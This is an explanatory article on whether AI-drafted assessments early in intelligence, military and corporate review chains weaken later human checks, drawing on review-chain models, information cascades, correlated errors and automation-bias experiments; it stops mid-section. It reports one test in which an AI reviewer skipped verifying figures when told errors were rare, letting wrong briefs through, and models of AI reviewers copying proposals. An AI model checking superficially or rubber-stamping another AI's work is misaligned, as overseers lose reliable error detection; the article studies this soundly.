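# Whether AI advice given early in a chain of command weakens later review

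## How an assessment passes through layers of review

In layered review, an assessment goes through several people, one after another, before anyone acts on it. Intelligence agencies, military staffs and large companies all work this way. An analyst writes a draft, a supervisor reads it, a more senior manager reads the supervisor's version, and someone at the end decides what to do. Each person or office that receives the assessment is a layer, and may change it or stop it from going further. The expectation is that if one reader misses a mistake, a later one may catch it.

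In some of these chains, the first draft now comes from an AI system. AI advice here means any assessment, score, draft or recommendation that a machine makes and a person in the chain uses. Whether the later layers still check as well as before matters in practice. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that AI had helped to produce a false report about a Chinese ship, and that the US military made plans to act on it in the spring of 2026.

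### An intelligence report

Petersen (2005), writing after more than thirty years in the profession, described three levels of review for a CIA report in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*. A mistake from one of Petersen's examples can be followed through these levels. The draft states that a country has acquired a technology, but the source reported only that the country was trying to acquire it.

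The analyst's supervisor, who is close to the subject, reviews the draft first. The supervisor edits the prose and checks whether the facts are right, whether the draft describes its sources accurately, and whether "a majority of the reporting" means a majority. A middle manager with a broader view and less expertise then asks what the argument assumes, what information is missing, and whether another explanation fits. Finally, an office director or a senior officer's staff reads the draft as an intelligent generalist would, mainly to judge whether the intended audience will find it convincing.

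Only the supervisor is well placed to catch the error about the technology. Petersen held the analyst and the first reviewer almost wholly accountable for facts and source descriptions, because higher levels are unlikely to catch errors in them. As an example, Petersen recalled a piece that mentioned the border area between China and Thailand, which share no border. Three reviewers therefore provide protection against plain factual mistakes that is closer to that of one reviewer. Petersen also warned that caveats tend to drop out as more analysts and reviewers handle a subject over the years. Organisation theorists call this loss of doubt uncertainty absorption.

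This is a veteran's view, from two decades ago, of how review ought to work, but official rules describe similar duties. ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, governs how analysts produce reports and how others evaluate them. The Belfer Center (2024), a Harvard research centre, counts five analytic standards and nine more detailed "tradecraft" standards in the directive. Department of Homeland Security rules provide for a product reviewer who checks finished reports for content, accuracy, tradecraft and message.

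AI enters this chain before drafting, during drafting and in the first check of the draft. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). If the tool misses a relevant item before drafting begins, the later text may not show the gap.

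In an April 2026 speech, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced that analysts would get AI "coworkers" in the coming years (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The tools will help draft key judgements (the main conclusions of a report), edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He also said that in 2025 the agency had more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

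Petersen gave the first-line supervisor the jobs of editing and checking tradecraft. A tool of the kind Ellis described could therefore be used both to draft a judgement and to compare it with the standards at the first check. If the same model does both, the two steps may well fail on the same cases. Errors that several layers tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they make an extra layer of review less useful.

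The next reader usually gets a finished text. According to an essay on AI and analysis in The Cipher Brief, intelligence tradecraft treats the finished product as its core deliverable. Under the directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, that text must include citations, source descriptions and summary statements about the sources, while "avoiding exhaustive source listings". The reader therefore has references to the evidence, but needs access and time to look up the source and see that it wrote "trying to acquire".

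Readers depend on a fairly new rule to tell whether AI had a part in an assessment. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 the same office issued a standard on citing open-source and commercial information that also covers AI-generated reporting and AI services. The 2017 version did not mention AI. According to Pangea Research, which quotes the new standard at length, analysts must now give enough detail for a reader to judge what a tool contributed; the same model can give different results with different prompts or settings. But the standard treats AI as a source to cite, and it is less clear that it covers a tool that rewords an analyst's own judgement about classified reporting.

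### A staff paper and a target nomination

Military headquarters rely on papers written by action officers, the staff who also make charts, give briefings and coordinate with other offices. Canter, who has held such posts in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, divides the work into five stages in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026). A requirement arises, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the analysis becomes a deliverable (a paper, a course of action or a decision brief), and the staff then follow it through. Before the commander sees the deliverable, other staff sections typically comment on it and a legal adviser reads it. Each reviewer looks mainly at the part within their own specialty. A logistics section that reads a plan for intercepting the technology in Petersen's example will check fuel and ships, and has little reason to re-examine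 the claim that there is anything to intercept.

The Pentagon has made AI available to nearly everyone who does this work. GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by the start of September the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and that the department was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

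Michael's figure was for people using AI "every day", whereas the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, reported that 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once in its first six months. Neither figure measures how many staff papers begin as machine drafts.

Michael gave the example of an employee who owes Congress an annual report. The employee can load the background papers into the system and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He offered this as an illustration of what users say, not as a measurement. The example suggests that drafting a report can itself serve as an informal check, because someone who writes from the background papers has to read much of the material and may notice that two papers disagree. That check may be lost when the employee uploads the papers instead.

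It is uncertain what replaces that reading. Michael said that the platform has guardrails and written policies, and that 50,000 people had signed up for training, or about one for every thirty users. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) noted that it was unclear what process the Pentagon has for reviewing the accuracy of such reports. Canter favours automating much staff work but thinks that with too much automation, an agency's workforce loses its critical thinking and the agency loses "the chain of human accountability".

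A target nomination follows a similar path, with higher stakes. An officer proposes a target, intelligence and operations staff examine the identification and the likely effects of a strike, a legal adviser reviews the proposal, and a commander approves or refuses it. Accounts of AI's place in this chain conflict. Michael said in June 2026 that people still develop target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help choose when to strike a target that someone else has selected. But in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cited multiple sources familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders in the war with Iran.

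Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson also describes AI entering early in the process (GZERO Media, 2026). More than 179 data feeds run into the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for operations. Manson reported that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The military says commanders still make the final call, but Manson sees the ability to cross-check weakening.

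The two versions may be compatible, if people compile the official list and the machine supplies some of the candidates. AI advice would then still come before the first human check. The volume also matters, because one person checking 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each. The actual time per target must be longer, since many people share the work and the system can process a target without an officer having nominated it, but nobody has published the figure.

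### A company recommendation

In a company the chain is often shorter and the rules looser. An analyst might recommend a supplier, saying it has enough capacity. A manager checks the recommendation and reduces it to a few slides, and an executive approves it. If the supplier has only announced plans to expand, the mistake is the same as in Petersen's example, and the slides probably won't include the document that would reveal it. Whether the manager learns that AI wrote the analysis depends on the company's rules and on whether the analyst mentions it.

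Outsiders mostly hear about AI in this chain when something goes wrong. For example, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on the use of AI in business after the research group GPTZero found numerous AI-generated errors in its case studies, according to the same article on the Pentagon's reports to Congress, citing the Financial Times. The account doesn't include how many people at the firm read the report before it was published, or what they checked.

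### Measuring a check

Scrutiny is the checking that a layer does. Researchers can measure it by effort, such as the minutes a reviewer spends or the source documents a reviewer opens, or by the detection rate, which is the share of errors reaching a layer that the layer catches. If ten faulty reports reach a supervisor and the supervisor stops six, the detection rate is 60 per cent. More effort does not always raise the detection rate. Petersen insisted that "Editing is NOT review" because a reviewer can spend an hour on a draft's prose and never open the one cable that contradicts it.

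Calculating a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are, which nobody does in ordinary work. Testers solve this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors. Organisations more often record the override rate, the share of machine recommendations that people reject or change. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because an officer who overrides one recommendation in ten may be catching the bad ones or choosing at random.

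Several other terms describe how checks fail:

- Automation bias is following a machine's output, or missing what it failed to flag, when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.
- Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because someone else shares it. No machine is necessary.
- An information cascade is a sequence in which people follow earlier choices and stop adding what they know themselves.

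One common remedy is blinded review, in which the second person forms a conclusion before seeing the first person's or the machine's.

### Reliance and deference

Accepting someone else's work is not in itself a failure. Martin's *AI and expertise* describes how decision-makers delegate observing and interpreting to an intelligence service because they cannot attend a foreign government's deliberations or watch an enemy's missiles themselves. A commander who redid every analyst's work would not need analysts. Relying on a source, whether a colleague or a model, is sensible when it is usually right and checking it takes a lot of work.

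Deference is a fault when it lets through an error that the reviewer could have caught, either with the evidence at hand or with evidence they had time to get. Agreement alone is not enough to distinguish this from reasonable deference. If 95 of every 100 drafts are correct and a reviewer approves all 100, the reviewer is right 95 times but catches none of the five incorrect drafts.

Such a reviewer may go unnoticed for years. *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay by Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely shows up as immediate error. The essay includes no measurements, but its argument is consistent with the arithmetic, since weak checking does little harm on most days when drafts are mostly right.

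### Three questions in one

Whether early AI advice weakens later review involves three questions. The first is whether the person who receives the AI's output defers to it. Defense One (2026) described work by researchers at Wharton, a US business school, who found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. The researchers called this pattern "cognitive surrender". Their finding is about a single person using a model, so it doesn't show what a supervisor does afterwards.

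The lack of a label showing that AI wrote a draft affects whether a supervisor defers to the analyst who submitted it. A supervisor who doesn't know that AI wrote the draft will probably give it the trust that the analyst earned through a different kind of work. A supervisor who does know might examine the draft more closely, or might assume that the AI has already checked the facts.

A remaining question is whether an AI draft weakens later review more than a human draft would. People also defer to human colleagues, and all-human chains have let serious errors through. To find out, researchers would need to compare two chains that handle similar cases, one starting from an AI's draft and the other from a person's, and count the errors that enter and leave each chain.

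A hypothetical example shows why both counts matter. Human analysts make errors in 10 of 100 reports, and reviewers catch 6, leaving 4. With AI drafts, only 5 of 100 reports contain errors, but reviewers have relaxed and catch just 1, which also leaves 4. The detection rate has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent, but the decision-maker is no worse off. If the AI drafts had contained 10 errors, the same relaxed reviewers would have missed 8. Scrutiny can weaken without making the final product worse, as long as the machine stays more accurate than the people it replaced. Most of the available evidence doesn't include an all-human chain for comparison. An experiment may compare people who see machine advice with people who see none, and an account of a failure usually covers only the chain that failed.

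There are five kinds of evidence on whether early AI advice weakens later review. Mathematical models show what should happen to errors under stated assumptions, but they can't establish that real reviewers fit those assumptions. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually test one person working with a machine. Fewer include a second checker or a manager, and very few include a whole chain. Records and surveys from working organisations cover real reviewers and real stakes, but usually nobody knows how many errors those reviewers missed. Reports of particular failures, from before AI and since, can show how a mistake got through review, but they leave out the mistakes that someone caught. Tests of review designs, such as blinded review, bear most directly on what an organisation should do, provided that the people tested resemble those in the chain.

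## What models of layered review predict

The simplest model of a review chain is a series of filters, each with some chance of error. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Sah and Stiglitz worked out the consequences for organisations that accept or reject projects.

One model of layered review compares a hierarchy with a "polyarchy". In the hierarchy, a lower office examines every project and forwards only the ones it approves to a higher office, which makes the final decision. In the polyarchy, two firms examine projects separately, and either can go ahead with a project alone. In terms borrowed from electrical circuits, the hierarchy's screens are in series and the polyarchy's are in parallel.

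Suppose each screen approves 90 per cent of good projects and 40 per cent of bad ones. Two screens in series approve 81 per cent of the good projects (0.9 × 0.9) and 16 per cent of the bad ones (0.4 × 0.4). Two in parallel, where one approval is enough, approve 99 per cent of the good projects and 64 per cent of the bad ones. An extra layer in series therefore removes bad projects but also loses some good ones. In an intelligence agency, those losses include sound warnings that a supervisor stops by mistake.

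### A three-layer example

Suppose analysts write 1,000 assessments, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and each of three layers of review catches 60 per cent of the errors that reach it. On average, the first layer lets through 20 of the 50 errors, the second 8, and the third 3.2.

If an AI system writes the drafts with the same error rate as the analysts, and the last two reviewers relax until each catches only 20 per cent of errors, 12.8 errors get through, four times as many as before. The organisation is no worse off only if the AI is wrong in at most 1.25 per cent of drafts, a quarter of the analysts' rate. If the first reviewer relaxes too, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

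| Detection rate at each layer | Errors left after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Highest AI error rate that leaves the chain no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 5% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 1.25% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 40 | 32 | 25.6 | 0.625% |

If the last two layers relax and each catch only 20 per cent of the errors that reach them, the organisation would need seven more reviewers with the same catch rate to get back below 3.2 errors.

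These figures are hypothetical, and they assume that every layer can catch every kind of error. Petersen's account of CIA review suggests that catching plain factual mistakes depends mostly on the first supervisor. If the upper two layers never catch such mistakes, 20 of the 50 escape whether or not those layers relax, because relaxing does harm only at a layer that used to catch errors.

### The incentive to check

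Sah and Stiglitz also considered how strict each screen should be. They found that screens in a hierarchy should be more lenient than screens in a polyarchy. The lower office knows that someone will recheck whatever it approves, and the higher office knows that someone has already checked whatever it receives. A firm in a polyarchy has neither assurance, and the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees.

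This lenient standard earns the organisation the most, because two very strict screens in series would reject too many good projects. In a simplified case with one type of good project and one type of bad, Sah and Stiglitz also found that screening should be looser when the mix of incoming projects is better. An accurate AI improves the mix of incoming drafts, so a well-run organisation might choose to check them less strictly. In social loafing, by contrast, the reviewer saves effort at the organisation's expense.

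They reached no general result on how much effort should go into each screen. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models that choice for one person who checks an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, the checker finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The checker is therefore more likely to find it in an early minute than in a later one. The checker weighs the time spent checking against c, the harm from an error that escapes, and R, the work of repairing one that is found, both measured in minutes.

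Checking is worth the time it takes only if the AI's error rate q is above a threshold, κ/(c − R). Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/threshold), which grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The threshold is then about 0.85 per cent. The formula gives about nine minutes of checking for a draft with a 5 per cent chance of error, and about two minutes for a draft with a 1.25 per cent chance. The detection rate drops from 83 per cent to 32 per cent, but 0.85 per cent of drafts go out wrong in both cases, because the checker has used the AI's improvement to save time.

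When this model is extended to a chain, a supervisor who checks for the best length of time passes on drafts with an error rate of 0.85 per cent, which is exactly the threshold. A manager who knows this, searches at the same speed and faces the same costs has no reason to check them again. The same holds for drafts by human analysts, because the calculation does not depend on who wrote them.

Mistaken beliefs about the AI do more harm. If an AI is wrong in more than 8.5 per cent of drafts and a checker believes it errs a tenth as often, the checker saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A checker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. An organisation would need 352 audited drafts of the same kind with no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below the threshold.

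Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI. The prompt set a price for each lookup and for each error that got through, so that a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong. When the stated error rate was 2 per cent, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 10 per cent and above, it checked every figure in every review. Partial checks were rare, although the model of a single checker predicts that checking increases gradually as the error rate rises.

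In another test, 30 per cent of the drafts were wrong, but the prompt gave the error rate as 3 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the prompt gave the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the 3 per cent rate as unverified made little difference. The reviewer corrected the error every time it opened a line that exposed it, so the missed errors came from not checking. The reviewer was an AI with costs written into its prompt, and an officer under deadline pressure may behave differently.

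### Information cascades

A diligent reviewer can also approve a wrong draft because agreeing is the sensible choice. This can start an information cascade, an idea that dates to 1992 papers by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. An AI gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Three reviewers then review the AI's answer in turn, each with separate evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

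The odds that the AI is right begin at 9 to 1. If the first reviewer's evidence points against the AI, the reviewer multiplies those odds by 3/7 and gets 27 to 7, or a 79 per cent chance that the AI is right. The reviewer should therefore approve. The second reviewer learns nothing from seeing this approval, because the first would have approved either way. If the second reviewer's evidence also points against the AI, the chance that the AI is right is again 79 per cent, and the third reviewer is in the same position.

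If all three privately disagree, the combined odds that the AI is right are 9 × (3/7)³, or about 0.71 to 1, which is a probability of 41 per cent. The reviewers have then approved an answer that was probably wrong, even though each was correct to approve it given what that reviewer knew.

The damage in this example is small. All three reviewers disagree with the AI in about 6 per cent of cases. Per 1,000 cases, overturning the AI each time this happens would correct about 34 errors and introduce about 24, reducing the total from 100 to 90. The damage is greater when the evidence that reviewers keep to themselves is better. If each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, each should still follow the AI when deciding alone, but pooling their evidence would reduce the errors from 100 to 56.

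False confidence may be a bigger problem. A commander who sees the AI's answer and three approvals might treat the approvals as independent evidence and put the odds that the answer is right at about 114 to 1, or 99 per cent. The true probability is still 90 per cent, because the reviewers would have approved any answer.

In this model, a less accurate human draft would get more scrutiny. If analysts are right only 65 per cent of the time, a reviewer whose evidence disagrees with the draft should overturn it, because the chance that it is right falls to 44 per cent. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) calls the threshold the "copying frontier", which is 70 per cent in this example. Once confidence in the earlier report reaches that level, no private evidence a reviewer could get would be strong enough to reverse the report.

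AI drafts might therefore weaken later review more than human drafts do if reviewers believe the AI is more accurate. Reviewers would copy a human expert just as readily if they believed the expert was right 90 per cent of the time. In Ye's model, reviewers cannot see how hard the first analyst worked, and they apply the same standard even when the analyst has made less effort. By the same logic, reviewers who believe an AI is right 90 per cent of the time will copy it on an unfamiliar subject where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, even though each would do better by ignoring it.

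### Uncertainty absorption

The cascade depends on reviewers passing on approvals without their evidence. If the first two had written "my own evidence points the other way", the third could have added another disagreement and stopped the draft. March and Simon (1993) discussed this kind of loss as "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. Sah and Stiglitz's model assumes a severe form of it, in which an office can tell the next one only whether it thinks a project is good or bad. If the lower office also shared what it had observed, the higher office could use both offices' observations, though sharing takes resources.

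Doubt can also disappear when each layer builds on the one before. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a source is reliable. The supervisor treats the source as reliable and, based on its account, is 80 per cent sure that the country has the technology. A manager treats that as settled too and is 80 per cent sure that the country will deploy it within a year. The final reader sees a forecast of 80 per cent, but if deployment depends on all three steps, the evidence supports only about 51 per cent.

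An AI tool that returns a single fluent answer adds another step at which doubts can be lost, before anyone has read the evidence. When a supervisor asks which parts of a draft are weak, an analyst who wrote it can recall their doubts, but one who pasted in an AI's text may never have had them. A tool that lists its sources and rival explanations could instead make doubts easier to notice.

### Correlated errors

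The three-layer example assumed that an error one reviewer misses is no harder for the next to catch. Suppose instead that 25 of the 50 errors are easy and every reviewer catches them, while the other 25 are hard and each reviewer catches only 20 per cent. The first layer still catches 60 per cent overall, but the 20 errors that remain are all hard. The second layer catches 4 of them and the third catches 3.2, so 12.8 get past all three layers.

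That total and the detection rates of 60, 20 and 20 per cent at the three layers are the same as in the chain whose last two reviewers relaxed, although nobody relaxed in this case. Falling detection rates therefore don't prove that later reviewers made less effort. Testers could tell the two cases apart by giving every layer fresh seeded errors of similar difficulty.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added shared errors to the Sah–Stiglitz model. They proved that the chance of every reviewer approving a bad proposal rises with the correlation between their errors. As the correlation approaches 1, the benefit of extra reviewers disappears. If three reviewers each approve half of all bad proposals and their errors are independent, 12.5 per cent of bad proposals pass all three. At a correlation of 0.6, about what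 Li and Hai measured between language models from different families, that share rises to about 28 per cent.

Even a small overlap in errors matters when individual reviewers are good. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, modelled one AI that makes a proposal and three AI reviewers, each right 90 per cent of the time. Three independent reviewers would all approve 0.1 per cent of wrong proposals. In Wang's model, all four AIs succeeded or failed together on one task in ten, which raised the figure to 10.1 per cent.

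Wang then modelled reviewers who each copied the proposal 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all three approved a wrong proposal rose to 59.6 per cent, and the error rate of the majority decision rose from 3.5 to 9.6 per cent. With blinded voting, the error rate stayed at 3.5 per cent. These reviewers vote together rather than work in a chain. The copying rate is also an assumption, so the figures show how sensitive review is to copying, not how often reviewers copy.

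Copying and shared errors can produce the same review results. Wang describes a pair of AIs, one proposing and one reviewing, in which the reviewer either copies the proposal 80 per cent of the time or shares the proposer's success or failure on 80 per cent of tasks. If both AIs are right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer catches 18 per cent of wrong proposals in either case. Hiding the proposal until the reviewer has decided raises the copying reviewer's detection rate to 90 per cent, but the rate for the reviewer with shared errors stays at 18 per cent. Blinded review would therefore solve the copying problem, but shared errors call for a reviewer with different evidence or a different way of reasoning.

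AI advice could make both problems worse. Ten offices that use one model may all get the same mistake from it, even though their analysts have different habits and blind spots.

### What agreement reveals

Ye worked out that agreement between the final report and the first draft is evidence of a good draft only if S + R is greater than 1. S (preservation) is the chance that a correct draft is still correct after review, and R (repair) is the chance that review corrects a wrong one.

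Suppose 90 per cent of drafts are correct, and reviewers preserve 95 per cent of the correct drafts and repair 60 per cent of the wrong ones. If the final version matches the draft, the chance that the draft was correct rises from 90 to about 96 per cent. If reviewers approve everything, the two versions always match, so a match leaves the chance at 90 per cent.

Ye mainly studies how to reward the person who writes the first report, who could be an analyst using AI. If later reviewers repair most mistakes, the final report will usually be right whether or not the analyst checked the AI's draft. An analyst rewarded only for the final result then has little reason to check, so strong later review can weaken the first check. In Ye's model, once review repairs at least half of the mistakes, rewarding agreement between the first and last versions works better than rewarding a correct result.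 When reviewers merely copy, rewarding agreement has no effect and the organisation has to reward correct results.

Agreement is even less informative when an AI decides what people see, as when a tool sifts data for analysts. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, proved that no amount of agreement among AI screeners is enough on its own to tell a correct consensus from a shared mistake. In their example, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120, so the experts know that 60 per cent of the papers they received were good. But any number of the 800 papers they never saw could also be good, so the AI may have found anywhere from 13 to 100 per cent of the good papers.

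People can only narrow that range without assumptions about the AI by judging some of the rejected papers. Judging a random sample of 192 would estimate the share of all 1,000 papers that were good but missed, to within five percentage points. An intelligence agency could similarly read some of the reporting that the tool discarded.

### When a later layer still adds protection

These models also predict that later review can work well after an AI draft. In the cascade example, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If one reviewer has evidence that is right 95 per cent of the time, and that evidence disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right falls to 32 per cent and the reviewer should overturn its answer. Doing so halves the number of errors, from 100 per 1,000 to 50. A supervisor who can open the original cable may have evidence this accurate, however many layers of review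 are above them.

In Ye's model, drafts below the copying frontier also benefit from longer chains, because each additional reviewer who brings fresh evidence raises the chance that review repairs a wrong draft. That chance levels off at the frontier, so the final report never becomes fully reliable.

In the incentive model, later review is more worthwhile when the reviewer searches faster or has more at stake. With Lijo's figures, the supervisor leaves an error rate of 0.85 per cent. A manager with direct access to the sources, who finds an error in an average of one minute instead of five, should spend another 1.6 minutes and would reduce the rate to 0.17 per cent. A manager who loses 6,000 minutes to an escaped error, instead of 600, should spend almost 12 minutes even at the slower speed.

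A reward for finding errors works in the same way, by raising the value of each one. But it has to grow as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the slower reviewer in Lijo's example would start to check only if finding an error were worth more than 5,000 minutes. Seeded errors could help, because they give reviewers more to find. A reward also needs a penalty for false alarms, or reviewers may reject good drafts, the problem that Sah and Stiglitz identified in any chain of approvals.

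### Assumptions that need testing

The most important unknown is how far detection rates fall, if at all, when a draft comes from an AI. The drop from 60 to 20 per cent was only an illustration. A direct test would put the same errors into drafts that reviewers believe people wrote and drafts they believe an AI wrote, then follow both sets through several layers of review.

Reviewers' beliefs also need measuring, because much of the predicted harm comes from people overestimating the AI's accuracy on the task at hand. An organisation could ask reviewers to estimate the AI's error rate and compare their answers with an audit. That comparison would not show whether reviewers adjust their effort to match their estimates, or whether they reduce it gradually or stop checking altogether, as the AI reviewer did. Models of effort also don't predict how much less effort a second checker makes simply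 because someone else has checked.

The cascade example assumes that people combine evidence correctly. Ye cites a 2021 experiment by Angrisani and colleagues in which people gave roughly the right weight to their own evidence but too little to the choices of those before them. If reviewers treat AI advice this way, they will copy it less than the model predicts. Ye also cites theoretical work by Dasaratha and He showing that people who overlook that several opinions share an origin can give the first one too much influence. Neither result settles how an officer responds to a machine's draft that a superior has already signed.

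Most of these models also limit reviewers to approving or rejecting. In practice, reviewers also rewrite passages, ask questions and send drafts back. A supervisor who asks "how do we know they have it?" may prompt the analyst to open the source, even though the supervisor has no contrary evidence. Models with only two choices omit both this benefit and the errors that reviewers introduce when they edit.

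## Experiments on one person given machine advice

Experiments can measure how much less carefully people check a draft when it comes from a machine, at least for the first person in the chain. Researchers who model layered review have to assume this amount. In the experiments, participants get a task and some advice, part of which is wrong, and researchers count how often they follow the wrong advice. Only some of these experiments also present the same advice as coming from a human, which shows whether the machine label matters.

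People can also rely too little on machine advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the machine does better.

### Biased advice and wrong advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants. The team recruited them in the US through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, according to the University of Washington. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and chose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

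Participants favoured neither group when they had no AI advice or when the AI recommended one candidate from each group. When the AI recommended only candidates from one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Whether the AI's bias matched common stereotypes or ran against them made little difference. The researchers simulated the AI but based its milder biases on tests of real language models. Participants' choices followed those biases as well.

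This is a large effect. But the candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice between them was a mistake, and letting an AI break a tie does not lower the quality of the employer's hires. The harm is discrimination, which a manager reviewing one shortlist would have trouble seeing because it becomes visible only across many. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and a colleague with the same preferences might have had as much influence.

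Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task with right answers. The workers saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31 per cent.

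Deference to the AI probably explains only part of this. In one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising that required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of workers handled that table correctly, although anyone who deferred to the AI would have got it right. Lack of knowledge may also explain many of the errors that workers missed elsewhere. In addition, no group saw the same figures attributed to a person.

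The researchers also made half the workers type the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. These workers flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, but such a small bonus is a weak test of whether incentives help.

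### The same advice from a person or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared human and AI advice directly. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work, a list that marked each of five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the score was harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the score to either a colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

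A teacher who kept the harsh score would be 3 points away from the fair grade. On average, teachers ended up 1.39 points away when the score was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away when it was labelled as an AI's, a difference of about 14 per cent. The researchers' regression estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the average distance under the colleague label. When the score was lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

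The machine label therefore weakened correction only for errors in one direction, and only by a fraction of a point. Teachers deferred much more to the score itself than to the label. Even when the wrong score had supposedly come from a colleague, and with the marked answers in front of them, teachers gave grades that were on average still almost half as far off as that score.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as able and responsible. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. On average, teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. An alarming intelligence assessment might seem rigorous in the way a harsh grade does, but that would need to be tested separately.

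In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn also compared human and machine advisers, this time on a military task. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that testing was still under way.

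People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, they switched most often if the advice came from the human analyst. When testing was supposedly still under way, they switched more often if it came from the AI.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time. Participants could not have known this in advance, so it was not unreasonable for them to trust an adviser with "extensive testing", even though doing so often led to a wrong answer. They had also committed to their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to defer to it.

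### How a better AI can reduce effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* examines how people's effort changes as an AI improves, first with a mathematical model and then in an experiment with professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good or bad. An AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. For good candidates, the scores have probability density a·s^(a−1), and for bad ones a·(1 − s)^(a−1). When a is 1, the score is useless. As a rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

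The recruiter can follow the AI's score or check the candidate, which always reveals whether the candidate is good. A right decision adds 1 to the recruiter's payoff, and checking subtracts C. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)). Checking is worthwhile only when this chance lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter is confident enough to follow the score.

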